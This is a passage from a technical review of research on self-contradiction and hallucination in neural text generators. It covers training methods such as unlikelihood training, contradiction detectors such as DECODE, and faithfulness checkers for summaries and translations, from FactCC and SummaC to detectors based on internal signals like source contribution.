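| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Contradictory | 12.5 | 248.9 |

After ordinary training, the network gave a neutral sentence a higher probability than a contradictory one only 18% of the time. Unlikelihood training raised this to 78%. The comparison with neutral sentences exaggerates the original problem, since a neutral sentence may be hard to predict just because it is on another subject. When the contradictory sentence was compared with one matched by triple, which is on the same subject, unlikelihood training raised the figure from 41% to 85%.

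In one example, the first speaker mentions working in real estate for 12 years. A contradictory reply repeats the sentence almost word for word but changes the number to 15, while a consistent reply rephrases it. The ordinary network gave the near-copy a perplexity of 3.1 and the paraphrase 3.9, so it rated the contradiction as more likely. Li, Roller and colleagues attribute the low perplexity of contradictions to this kind of word overlap, combined with an inability to judge coherence. Unlikelihood training raised the near-copy's perplexity to 17.6, a much smaller increase than for most contradictions.

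They also used the method to reduce copying, with a separate penalty on any generated token that belonged to a word sequence already in the input. In conversations based on Wikipedia passages, the overlap rate with the input was 16% for people and 44% for the ordinary network. The penalty reduced the network's rate to 23% but made its replies slightly less similar to the human ones.

The gains against contradiction were smaller in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictory replies rose only from 35.9 to 63.5. All these results concern sentences the researchers supplied, and Nie and colleagues point out that the experiment did not measure how often the model contradicted itself when writing its own replies.

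### DECODE

To build the DECODE dataset, Nie and colleagues asked annotators to continue existing conversations so that the last line contradicted something the same speaker had said before. The annotators wrote 17,713 such dialogues and marked the earlier lines involved in each contradiction. For development and testing, the researchers set aside 4,121 dialogues whose contradictions were confirmed by three other people. The dataset contains as many dialogues without contradictions as with them. Another test set contained 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which ended with the chatbot contradicting itself.

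They then compared two ways of using the same pretrained network, RoBERTa, as a detector. One gave it the whole conversation and the last line at once. The other paired the last line, uₙ, with each earlier line by the same speaker and took the highest score:

contradiction score = max f(uᵢ, uₙ)

Here f is the network's estimate that two lines contradict each other. The detector reports a contradiction if the highest estimate is above 0.5, and the pair that produced it shows where the conflict is.

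| Accuracy on | Whole conversation | Pairs of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written dialogues | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Conversations with chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Human-written dialogues, contradicted lines removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The last row helps explain why the pairwise detector transferred better to chatbots. In one dialogue, a speaker calls sprouts and liver disgusting and later says they sound delicious. There is no contradiction once the first remark is removed, but the whole-conversation detector still flagged a contradiction in about two thirds of such cases. It had apparently learned what annotators' last lines tend to look like, which is little help with lines written by chatbots. The pairwise detector has to compare statements, although it also raised a false alarm in about a fifth of these cases.

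When a detector compares only pairs of a chatbot's own statements, its input leaves out what the other person said. If someone asks the chatbot whether it has been to France and it answers "No, never", the detector has no record of what the chatbot is denying.

Human-written examples were also better training data than automatically labelled ones. On the chatbot conversations, the pairwise detector reached 75.3% when trained on Dialogue NLI, barely more than the 73.2% it reached with two general entailment datasets. Researchers still kept using both dialogue datasets, as *MoCoRP* (2025) describes.

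Balanced tests make detection look easier than it is. In the full record of the chatbot conversations, only 381 of 8,933 lines were contradictory. The detector found 74% of these, but only 24% of the lines it flagged were contradictory. It may do even worse in everyday use, because the researchers had told some participants to goad the chatbots into contradicting themselves. The false alarms matter less when a developer compares whole systems, since each chatbot's average detector score correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found.

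Nie and colleagues also used the detector to choose among candidate replies from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters.

| Decoding method | Contradictions according to people | Contradictions according to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Beam search, re-ranked | 32.0% | 22.7% |
| Top-k sampling | 31.8% | 29.0% |
| Top-k sampling, re-ranked | 25.6% | 1.1% |

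These rates are high because half of the test cases came from conversations in which a chatbot had contradicted itself. Re-ranking helped, but much less than it appears to when measured by the detector's own scores. A system that picks the best-scoring of 40 samples will sometimes pick a contradictory reply that the detector failed to flag. With beam search, the candidates were often slight rewordings of one another, so when one was contradictory, most of the others were too.

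Before re-ranking, beam search produced more contradictions than sampling. In the earlier example of a summariser guessing a bridge's opening year, searching for the most probable output removed the contradiction. But in a conversation, the first answer is already fixed. If the model gives that answer too little weight, the most probable reply is the one most common in the training data.

### Lists with no consistent reply

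Re-ranking can succeed only if at least one candidate is consistent. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) tested for such a candidate using yes-or-no questions in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*. For example, they put "Yeah I'm in North Carolina" into the conversation as the chatbot's earlier line and then asked "Aren't you in South Carolina?" An automatic classifier judged whether each of ten candidate replies meant yes or no.

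They measured the share of lists with at least one consistent reply (certainty), and the average share of consistent replies within those lists (variety). Multiplying the two gives the share of all candidates that were consistent. For questions that required "no", the largest model they tested from Blender, the same family of chatbots as BlenderBot, produced these results:

| Method | Certainty | Variety | All candidates that were consistent |
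|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 76.8% | 73.7% | 57% |
| Nucleus sampling | 99.4% | 46.2% | 46% |
| Further ordinary training, beam search | 99.6% | 75.9% | 76% |
| Unlikelihood training (α = 10), beam search | 93.7% | 96.8% | 91% |

With beam search alone, all ten candidate replies were contradictory for almost a quarter of the questions, so even a perfect detector could not have picked a consistent one. For the best model in the study, a version of DialoGPT, this happened on about 8% of questions. Widening the beam to 40 gave another version of DialoGPT at least one consistent candidate for every question, but lowered the share of its candidates that were consistent from 67% to 58%.

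The study provides evidence on generated replies, which the original unlikelihood experiment lacked. The last two rows give the fair comparison, since both models had further training on the same data. For questions that required "yes", the share of consistent candidates rose even more, from 41% to 88%. The model with further ordinary training had tended to answer "no" whatever the question, and the penalty largely corrected this. But the unlikelihood model's ten candidates were also more alike, so when it was wrong, all ten were more often wrong.

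### From noisy targets to self-contradiction

The argument that noisy data cause self-contradiction starts with training targets that contain details the input doesn't support. A model trained on these targets learns to add details of its own. Because the input doesn't determine these details, the model spreads its probability over several possibilities. When the same detail comes up again, the two mentions agree reliably only if the model uses what it has already written.

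Suppose that the possible values of a detail have probabilities p₁ … pₙ. At the second mention, the model repeats its first choice with probability c and otherwise guesses afresh. The probability of a contradiction is then

(1 − c) × (1 − p₁² − … − pₙ²)

With ten equally likely values and c = 0.95, the chance of contradicting a detail is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. If a text mentions 20 such details twice each, the chance of at least one contradiction is about 60%. Halving the number of invented details reduces it to about 37%. Noisy targets can therefore lead to contradictions even in a model that usually reuses the details it wrote earlier, and the risk is higher in long stories and reasoning traces. But if c were 1, the model could invent any number of details without contradicting itself.

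The evidence for the first step is good. Besides the experiments on summaries and tables, *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) found that more than 60% of the responses in standard datasets for knowledge-based conversation contained hallucinations, and that models trained on them hallucinated even more often. But that study measured unsupported content, not self-contradiction. The unlikelihood results show that changing the training examples can reduce contradictions, but the researchers did so by adding labelled bad examples, not by removing noise.

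Researchers do not appear to have tested this directly by varying the share of unsupported targets and counting the contradictions in freely generated text. The evidence that such targets cause contradictions is therefore weaker than the evidence for copying, where Khayrallah and Koehn added copied targets in measured amounts and counted the copies in the output.

The closest experiment concerns c, the tendency to reuse earlier statements. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people. The networks learned to use facts given earlier in a text when documents repeated each fact in different words, but never when each document stated a fact only once.

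The researchers then made some documents contradict themselves by changing facts in the first paragraph about a person but not in the second. After training, they gave the network a passage about people who were not in its training data and had it complete a sentence with a fact from the passage.

| Facts changed in training | Correct, all people equally common | Correct, some people much more common |
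|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

More contradictions in training therefore made the network less likely to use what the text had already stated, which should lower c. But the noise consisted of contradictions rather than unsupported details, and the researchers supplied the earlier statements, so the network never had to stay consistent with its own writing.

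Kim and colleagues found that a network trained on perfectly consistent documents followed the passage even when the passage was wrong and the network had confidently learned the right answer. They therefore do not conclude that developers should remove all such noise. In a longer text, a network trained this way might avoid contradicting itself by repeating its first mistake.

Later training can also change this balance. In tests of two language models on passages that conflicted with what they had learned, Pythia-6.9B followed the passage in 5% of cases before training on instructions and 78% afterwards. For OLMo-7B, the figure rose from 39% to 72%. Chat assistants may therefore stay closer to earlier statements than their original training data would suggest.

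## Detectors that compare the output with its source, 2019 to 2026

Most detectors of errors in summaries and translations look for hallucinations, so they compare the output with its source. The invented news item about the Mill Lane footbridge shows how each design works. It has two sentences: the bridge closed on 3 March after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports, and the council expects repairs to take six weeks. Suppose a detector checks this summary: "The Mill Lane footbridge has closed because of cracks. Repairs should take six weeks. The bridge opened in 1962." The news item supports every sentence except the last.

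### Entailment classifiers

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a classifier called FactCC. It takes in the whole source and one summary sentence, and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. Hand-labelled examples were too expensive, so the researchers made about a million artificial ones from news articles:

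1. Take a random sentence from an article and label it consistent.
2. Translate the sentence into another language and back, and label the resulting paraphrase consistent.
3. Negate these sentences, or swap a name, number or pronoun, and label the results inconsistent.

They also repeated or deleted random words, so that the classifier would tolerate clumsy output. On 503 hand-labelled sentences from real summarisers, FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent sentences that a detector accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. The same network trained on ordinary entailment data scored 52%.

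The first step directly trains FactCC to label an unchanged source sentence as correct. The third step takes its substituted names and numbers from the same article, so FactCC gets few training examples of details that are absent from the source, such as the year 1962. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense. They added that it cannot handle errors that depend on several summary sentences, such as inconsistent times, because it checks one sentence at a time.

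*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) showed that ordinary entailment models work much better when they compare single sentences, the kind of text they were trained on. In one example, a model given a whole article and its summary gave a 0.91 probability of entailment, although the article didn't support the summary's last sentence. When the same model compared one pair of sentences at a time, the highest probability it gave for that last sentence was 0.04.

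The simpler version of SummaC computes an entailment probability E for every pair of source sentence i and summary sentence j. It keeps the best-supporting source sentence for each summary sentence and averages the results:

score = average over j of (max over i of Eᵢⱼ)

For the footbridge summary, the probabilities might be as follows.

| | "Closed because of cracks" | "Six weeks" | "Opened in 1962" |
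|---|---|---|---|
| First source sentence | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Second source sentence | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Best support | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The score is 0.65, and the last column shows where the problem is. But averaging hides isolated errors in longer texts. If 19 sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.02, the average is still 0.93.

The maximum also depends on a single probability, which may be wrong. A second version of SummaC therefore sorts all the probabilities for a summary sentence into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples.

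Comparing sentences in pairs can fail when a summary sentence combines facts from different source sentences. The earlier good summary, "Cracks have closed the Mill Lane footbridge, and repairs should take six weeks", draws on both source sentences, and neither entails all of it. SummaC might give this summary a low score and the copy a nearly perfect one. Laban and colleagues tried blocks of two neighbouring source sentences, which can't help when the facts are further apart. The blocks raised the balanced accuracy of the second version only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

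### Asking questions about the summary

Another design turns the summary into questions and looks for the answers in the source. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) presents a version called QAGS. One network writes questions whose answers are names and noun phrases in the summary. A second network answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average similarity between the two answers across all questions.

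For the footbridge summary, the questions might be "What closed the bridge?", "How long should repairs take?" and "When did the bridge open?" The source and the summary give the same answers to the first two, but the source doesn't answer the third, so the score is 0.67. In a real example, a summary said the rugby player Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season, but the answer from the source was Joel Moon.

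QAGS measures the similarity of two answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of words in one answer that also occur in the other) with recall R (the same share in the other direction):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

"Six weeks" and "about six weeks" get an F1 of 0.8, although they hardly differ in meaning. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found the same weakness in a similar method, which gave "Donald Trump" a lower score when the answer it was compared with also included his title. They checked 100 of their questions by hand. About 94% were mostly grammatical and matched the intended answer, but the answering network behaved correctly on only 78%. It often failed to recognise that a question had no answer in the source, or wrongly reported that it had none, and it made more mistakes on long articles.

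QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements on CNN/DailyMail but only 0.17 on XSum, whose summaries use more new wording. The best word-overlap measures reached 0.30 and 0.13 respectively. So many facts in XSum's target summaries were missing from the articles that Wang and colleagues put each article's original introductory sentence back before collecting human judgements.

They also point out that a summary identical to its source trivially gets the maximum score. The measure can also miss self-contradictions. If a summary gives the bridge's opening year as both 1962 and 1974, the answering network returns only its top-ranked answer from the summary, so the conflict does not affect the score.

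### Labelling each word

A score for a whole summary doesn't show which words are wrong. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, trained a network to label every token of an output as supported by the source or hallucinated. They made the training examples automatically by removing words from a correct target and having BART fill the gaps without seeing the source. If the target is "The bridge closed after inspectors found cracks", BART might write "The bridge closed after police found explosives". A program then aligned the two versions and labelled the changed words, here "police" and "explosives", as hallucinated.

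This labelling is crude because it also marks harmless synonyms as errors. The detector still found errors in Chinese–English translations far better than simple rules did. On the output of an ordinary translation network, it reached an F1 of 0.66 for hallucinated tokens, compared with 0.29 for the best simple method. On the output of a pretrained network, which hallucinated less, it reached 0.42, compared with 0.10.

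For XSum summaries, the advantage nearly disappeared. The detector's F1 was between 0.55 and 0.66 for four summarisers, while a rule that marks every word missing from the article scored between 0.54 and 0.57. Allowing for synonyms raised the rule's best result to 0.64. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the detector's 512-token input limit lowered its score by cutting an average of 158 tokens from each article. The detector also marked too many tokens, 49% to 58% compared with the 38% to 53% that people marked.

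Developers can also use these labels to leave suspect words out of the training loss, much as Goyal and colleagues did with high-loss tokens. Zhou and colleagues tested this on noisy, web-crawled Sinhala–English pairs. With ten million English words of this data, ordinary training produced a useless translator with a BLEU score of 0.1. Ignoring the flagged words raised the score to 5.2, which is still poor.

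### Splitting the output into claims

A sentence can be partly right. "The Mill Lane footbridge, which opened in 1962, has closed because of cracks" contains three claims: the bridge opened in 1962, it has closed, and cracks are the reason. A detector that checks each claim separately can report that the source supports two of the three. Checking claims separately also helps with the good summary that SummaC might reject, because each of its claims needs support from only one source sentence.

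Early detectors used grammar to divide the text. In 2019 Goodrich and colleagues extracted triples such as (footbridge, closed on, 3 March) from the summary and the source and measured how many of the summary's triples also occurred in the source. According to Kryściński and colleagues, this method had trouble with negation and with synonyms for the same relation. DAE, a 2020 detector by Goyal and Durrett, checks whether the source entails each grammatical link between two words, such as the link between "opened" and "1962".

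Language models later made it possible to split text into short, plain statements. *FActScore* (2023), by Min, Krishna and colleagues, splits a biography this way and reports the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. Human checkers found that this share was 58% for biographies written by ChatGPT. The same procedure measures faithfulness if the checker uses the input text instead of Wikipedia. The result depends on the splitting step, which has to replace words such as "it" with the right name. Because the procedure checks each statement separately, it does not test whether the statements agree with one another.

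Laban and colleagues compared several of these designs on six collections of hand-labelled news summaries. They included QuestEval, a question-based detector that also generates questions from the source to find omissions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Documents per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Names missing from the source | 56.8% | 55,900 |
| Entailment, whole document at once | 61.3% | 6,200 |
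| FactCC | 62.8% | 13,900 |
| DAE | 64.2% | 755 |
| FEQA | 58.7% | 34 |
| QuestEval | 69.4% | 23 |
| SummaC, average of best support | 72.1% | 435 |
| SummaC, learned weights | 74.4% | 433 |

FactCC scored 76% on its own test set but 58% on summaries from XSum, which often contain new details. Even the best detector in the table was wrong roughly a quarter of the time, so one detector's verdict on a summary is weak evidence.

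### Measuring copied text

Coverage and density are two standard measures of how much a summary copies. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, introduced them to compare the writing styles of different news publishers. Their procedure moves through the summary from left to right and marks the longest sequence of words at each point that also occurs in the source. If the marked fragments have lengths f₁ … fₖ and the summary has m words, then

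coverage = (f₁ + … + fₖ) / m

density = (f₁² + … + fₖ²) / m

Coverage is the share of words that come from the source. Density gives long fragments more weight. It is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, counting new words as zero. For an exact copy, density equals the length of the text. These are the values for the four footbridge outputs introduced earlier, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

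| Output | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Good summary | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| Copy | 1.00 | 25.0 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| Unsupported detail | 0.62 | 1.5 |

Density clearly separates the copy from the other three. Neither density nor coverage shows whether a statement is true. In an example from Durmus, He and Diab, the source reports that the world's oldest person died a few weeks after her 117th birthday and that she was born on March 5, 1898. A summariser attached the birth date to her death and wrote that she had died on March 5, 1898. Every word of the summary comes from the source, so its coverage is 1.00, and its density is 5.2.

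### Word overlap did as well as trained detectors

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, compared density with FactCC and a later version of DAE, using human ratings of 16 summarisers on CNN/DailyMail. Density correlated with the ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC. Both trained detectors correlated more strongly with density than with the human ratings. FactCC's correlation was 0.59 with density and 0.36 with the ratings, and DAE's was 0.76 with density and 0.38 with the ratings.

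Developers often want to know which of two systems is more faithful, so Durmus and colleagues counted how often each measure ranked a pair of systems in the same order as people did. They repeated the count for the better systems, which people had rated above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and whose density was below 30.

| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs within the better group |
|---|---|---|
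| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| New detector, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Within the better group, the existing detectors did worse than the 50% expected by chance. The systems in this group copied similar amounts, so overlap could no longer be used to distinguish them. The exact percentages are uncertain because the group was small, but these were the systems that developers most wanted to compare.

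The last row shows that the dependence on overlap was at least partly avoidable. Durmus and colleagues trained a network on FactCC's artificial examples and added a second component, trained to predict density from the network's internal representation of the text. They also trained the network to make this prediction fail, which pushed it to judge faithfulness by other signs. Without the second component, the same network got 77.9% of all pairs right and 27.7% of those within the better group.

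Some correlation between detectors' scores and copying is legitimate, since copied sentences are usually faithful. Wang and colleagues told their human judges to mark copies of article sentences as consistent. The amount of copying in the test data also matters. When Durmus, He and Diab collected their ratings, they left out sentences copied whole or as one unbroken piece. Overlap with the source then had a correlation of only about 0.12 to 0.16 with faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail and no significant correlation on XSum, while FEQA reached 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum. The finding from 2022 therefore means that a high correlation with human ratings is poor evidence for a detector when some of the rated systems copy much more than others, but not that every detector only measures overlap.

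### Separating better summaries from more copying

The same problem affects claims that a new training method makes summaries more faithful, because the method may simply make them copy more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, found that summarisers with higher coverage got higher scores from FactCC, DAE and an entailment model. They then measured how much faithfulness copying alone could provide.

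Ladhak and colleagues sorted Gigaword's training headlines by coverage, divided them into quarters, and trained the same network, BART, on each quarter. The four models used no method for improving faithfulness, so they served as controls. For 200 articles, three people judged whether each model's headline was faithful. Plotting faithfulness against coverage for the four controls gives a curve, and a new method is a real improvement only if it lies above that curve. Ladhak and colleagues call this comparison effective faithfulness.

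| System | Coverage | Faithful | Controls at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | – |
| Control, second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | – |
| Control, third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Control, most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | – |
| Ordinary training on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training only on words that DAE accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
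| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The last column interpolates linearly between the four controls. Loss truncation, Kang and Hashimoto's method of skipping the training examples with the highest losses, looks nearly four points more faithful than ordinary training. But it also copies more, and a control that copies the same amount is about as faithful. The 0.6-point gap between them is too small to mean much with 200 articles. On wikiHow, a collection of how-to instructions, training on the words that DAE accepts gave more faithful output than the controls at the same level of copying, while loss truncation again did not.

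Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, takes one summary from each of the four controls, discards those that a retrained FactCC classifies as unfaithful, and returns the one with the least copying. Its summaries were more faithful than those from ordinary training and copied less. When human judgements replaced FactCC, the selected headlines were 98% faithful at a coverage of only 63.6%. The four candidates therefore usually included a faithful rewording, and the difficulty was in recognising it.

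### Copied sentences can still mislead

Copying also does not guarantee a faithful summary. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examined 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had assembled from sentences or parts of sentences in 100 news articles. It found at least one of five kinds of problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "that" or "he" now refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
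| Such a word has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| A connection such as "but" now joins the wrong statements | 1.1% |
| One side of such a connection is missing | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest but leave behind thousands of pounds of rubbish, which an Indian army team planned to clean up. A summariser kept the sentence about failed climbs and the one beginning "That's why", but dropped the mention of rubbish between them. The summary therefore suggests that the team is going because climbers fail.

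Most of the summaries in the 30.3% leave something unclear without making a false statement. The first and third problems, which do change the meaning, were much rarer. Existing detectors' scores correlated only weakly with the total number of problems, at 0.05 for DAE, 0.11 for FactCC and 0.17 for QuestEval. A detector that checks sentences separately finds each one in the source, so it has no basis for flagging an error.

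Zhang and colleagues built ExtEval to detect these problems. It checks whether each referring word points to the same thing in the summary as in the article, looks for connecting words whose counterpart is missing, and compares the emotional tone of the two texts. ExtEval reached a correlation of 0.54. It reported 32 wrong references, 28 of them correctly, but found fewer than half of those that people had marked.

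### What these detectors miss

All the designs pass the footbridge copy, because the source contains every sentence, word and claim in it.

It is harder to predict whether these detectors will catch self-contradiction. They should catch the earlier self-contradictory summary, because it also conflicts with its source. But suppose the article also contains the sentence "In January the council promised to keep the footbridge open during repairs". A summary might read "The footbridge will stay open during repairs. The footbridge has closed for repairs." An entailment model might treat the January promise as a fact and give the first sentence a probability of 0.85. It might give the second 0.95 because the article reports the closure. SummaC would average these to 0.90, although the two sentences can't both be true.

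Here the detector wrongly accepted the first sentence. Such mistakes are likely when an article reports changing plans, witnesses who disagree, or figures from different years, and the summary leaves out the date or the speaker.

Copying is easier to deal with, because a developer can report density next to the faithfulness score and reject outputs that fail either test. The density test would catch a copy that passes on faithfulness. The limit on density can be the density of good human-written summaries of similar length for the same task, or a curve like the one Ladhak and colleagues used. A fixed limit would be misleading, because the density of a copy grows with its length.

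Small edits can make a copy harder to detect from its density. Changing "3 March" to "5 March" in the footbridge copy replaces only one word in 25, but it breaks the long fragment in two and lowers density from 25.0 to 14.4. Coverage falls only to 0.96, so it is useful to report both. Like the overlap test from 2018, both measures can miss close paraphrases and penalise names that a good output has to repeat.

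Pairing a faithfulness score with an overlap measure matters even more when a developer trains a generator to raise the score, since copying is an easy way to raise it. But the overlap measure doesn't help detect self-contradiction.

### Newer checkers and benchmarks

Developers can now also give a language model the source and the output and ask whether the source supports the output. The model needs no special training and can combine facts from distant parts of a document, but using a large model for every sentence is expensive. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained a much smaller model to do the same task. To address the weakness of comparing sentences in pairs, they had GPT-4 write artificial examples in which a claim depends on several sentences of a document, so that removing one leaves the claim unsupported. Their 770-million-parameter model roughly matched GPT-4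 on a collection of existing datasets, with about 75% balanced accuracy, at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

That figure resembles SummaC's 74%, but the texts were different and included answers by language models, whose errors are often subtler than those of older summarisers. *FaithBench* (2024), by Bao and colleagues, covers difficult cases. It contains summaries, written by ten language models and labelled by human experts, on which popular detectors had disagreed. Even the best detectors were right only about half the time, and GPT-4o did no better as a judge. Choosing cases on which detectors disagree guarantees that many of their verdicts will be wrong, so the result does not measure their accuracy on ordinary summaries. It does show that agreement among detectors on easy cases is a poor guide to how they perform on hard ones.

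*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), by Jacovi and colleagues, tests whether language models can answer requests using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. Several language models from different companies judge each response, and the benchmark averages their verdicts because a model may favour its own answers. The judges first disqualify responses that don't properly address the user's request, then score the rest on whether the document supports every claim. The first step should catch a response that merely repeats the document when the user asked for something else, provided the judges treat this as a failure to address the request.

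## Detectors that read the model's internal signals, 2021 to 2026

Some detectors use numbers that the generator computes while it writes. These include the probability of each token, the attention given to each input word, and the hidden states, which are lists of numbers passed between the network's layers. Researchers developed most of these detectors to find translations unrelated to their source, so the detectors check for low confidence or little use of the input, and an untranslated copy may show neither sign.

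### How much each word contributed

When a translation network chooses its next word, it draws on the source sentence and on the words it has already written. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured each word's share. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score of the chosen word and works backwards through the network. Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to how much each one raised its value. If three inputs added 3, 1 and −2 to a unit, the first gets three quarters of its relevance, the second a quarter and the third nothing. The total stays the same throughout, so at every step t

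R_t(source) + R_t(earlier output) = 1

These are invented contributions for translating "Die Brücke ist gesperrt":

| Next word | Die | Brücke | ist | gesperrt | Earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| bridge | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| is | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| closed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The source contributes 1.0 to the first word, then 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 to the next three. Voita and colleagues found a similar decline in real English–French translation. When they made the network continue from the opening of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share dropped sharply, even if that opening was a single token. This supported an older idea that a network hallucinates when it relies too much on its own output and too little on the source. But the researchers had supplied the openings, so these were not the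 network's own hallucinations.

### Concentrated and static contributions

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea on text that a network had generated itself. They misspelled or capitalised words in English sentences, or inserted a random token at the start, and kept the cases where the Chinese translation changed completely. In one example, a few typing errors changed the translation of a sentence about Republicans abroad into one about administrators' right to delete comments. This produced 2,200 pairs, each containing a normal translation and a hallucination.

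The hallucinations differed in that the source's contribution came from fewer source words, often those at the start of the sentence, and stayed nearly the same from one output word to the next. The source's total share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1, so low source contribution did not explain them.

Xu and colleagues measured the second pattern by comparing the source contributions at neighbouring steps using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. The average similarity between neighbouring rows in the table above is 0.49. It would be 1 if the network had drawn on "Die" in the same way for every word.

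Their detector is a network with fewer than 400 parameters. Its nine inputs are the contributions of a few words at each end of the source and several versions of the similarity score. They trained it on about 1,000 artificial examples and tested it on human-labelled natural translations (423 from German into English and 408 from English into Chinese). The table gives the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one, which would be 50% for guessing.

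| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Translation network's own probability | 37.7% | 49.8% |
| Same inputs computed from attention | 70.1% | 68.6% |
| LASER (similarity of source and output) | 89.5% | 75.3% |
| XLM-R trained on 300,000 artificial examples | 45.6% | 93.3% |
| Contributions | 91.4% | 96.5% |

Most of the detector's success came from the similarity scores. Removing them lowered its AUC to 76.6% and 80.0%, while removing the contributions of individual source words barely changed it.

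The test sets contained far more hallucinations than normal output does. When the detector was run on translations of 10,000 ordinary news sentences, only nine of the 20 it ranked most suspicious were hallucinations. Keeping only those that LASER also flagged left nine translations, eight of them hallucinations, but this stricter rule would also miss more hallucinations.

### Which signal finds which error

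Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, used neither damaged inputs nor unfamiliar subject matter. From about 1.3 million German–English translations, they selected 3,415, mostly ones that at least one detection method rated as suspicious, and had professional translators label them. Even in this selection, 60% were correct and only 294 were hallucinations:

- 118 were fully detached from the source. A sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
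- 90 were strongly detached but kept something. A complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm became a description of a hotel there.
- 86 were oscillatory, meaning that they repeated words or phrases.

The simplest signal was the network's confidence, its average log-probability per token:

confidence = [log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)] / n

This method requires no extra computation, since the network already calculates these probabilities. It found more hallucinations than any other method that works without a human translation, and about as many as COMET, which needs one. Zhou and colleagues' word-labelling detector, which was trained on artificial substitutions, was among the worst and mostly flagged correct translations.

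Almost all translations with heavy attention to the source's end-of-sentence marker were correct, although researchers had often treated this pattern as a sign of hallucination. Counting the source words that received little attention worked much better, but a detector based on the model's confidence had already found most of the hallucinations this method detected.

Confidence did well here but failed in Xu and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that their test used talks and legal texts unlike their networks' training data. They found that rare words could lower the probability of a faithful translation, while a hallucination made of common words could get a high probability.

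Dale, Voita and colleagues added source contribution to the comparison in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), using the same labelled translations. They computed source contribution with ALTI+, a faster method from *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022). In the table, "precision" is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations of the stated kind when the threshold is low enough to catch 90% of such hallucinations.

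| Signal | AUC, all types | Precision, all types | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 83.0% | 13.9% | 93.5% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 84.9% | 12.5% | 98.7% | 67.4% |
| LaBSE (similarity of source and output) | 91.7% | 25.9% | 98.5% | 70.3% |

Source contribution was twice as precise as confidence at detecting fully detached translations. Across all types of hallucination, its precision was 12.5%, barely better than the roughly 9.5% that flagging every translation would achieve. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over the whole output hides errors that affect only part of it.

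Their result for fully detached translations seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that hallucinations have a slightly higher source contribution. The two groups calculated contributions differently and studied different kinds of errors, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A low total contribution is therefore a less general sign of hallucination than it first appeared.

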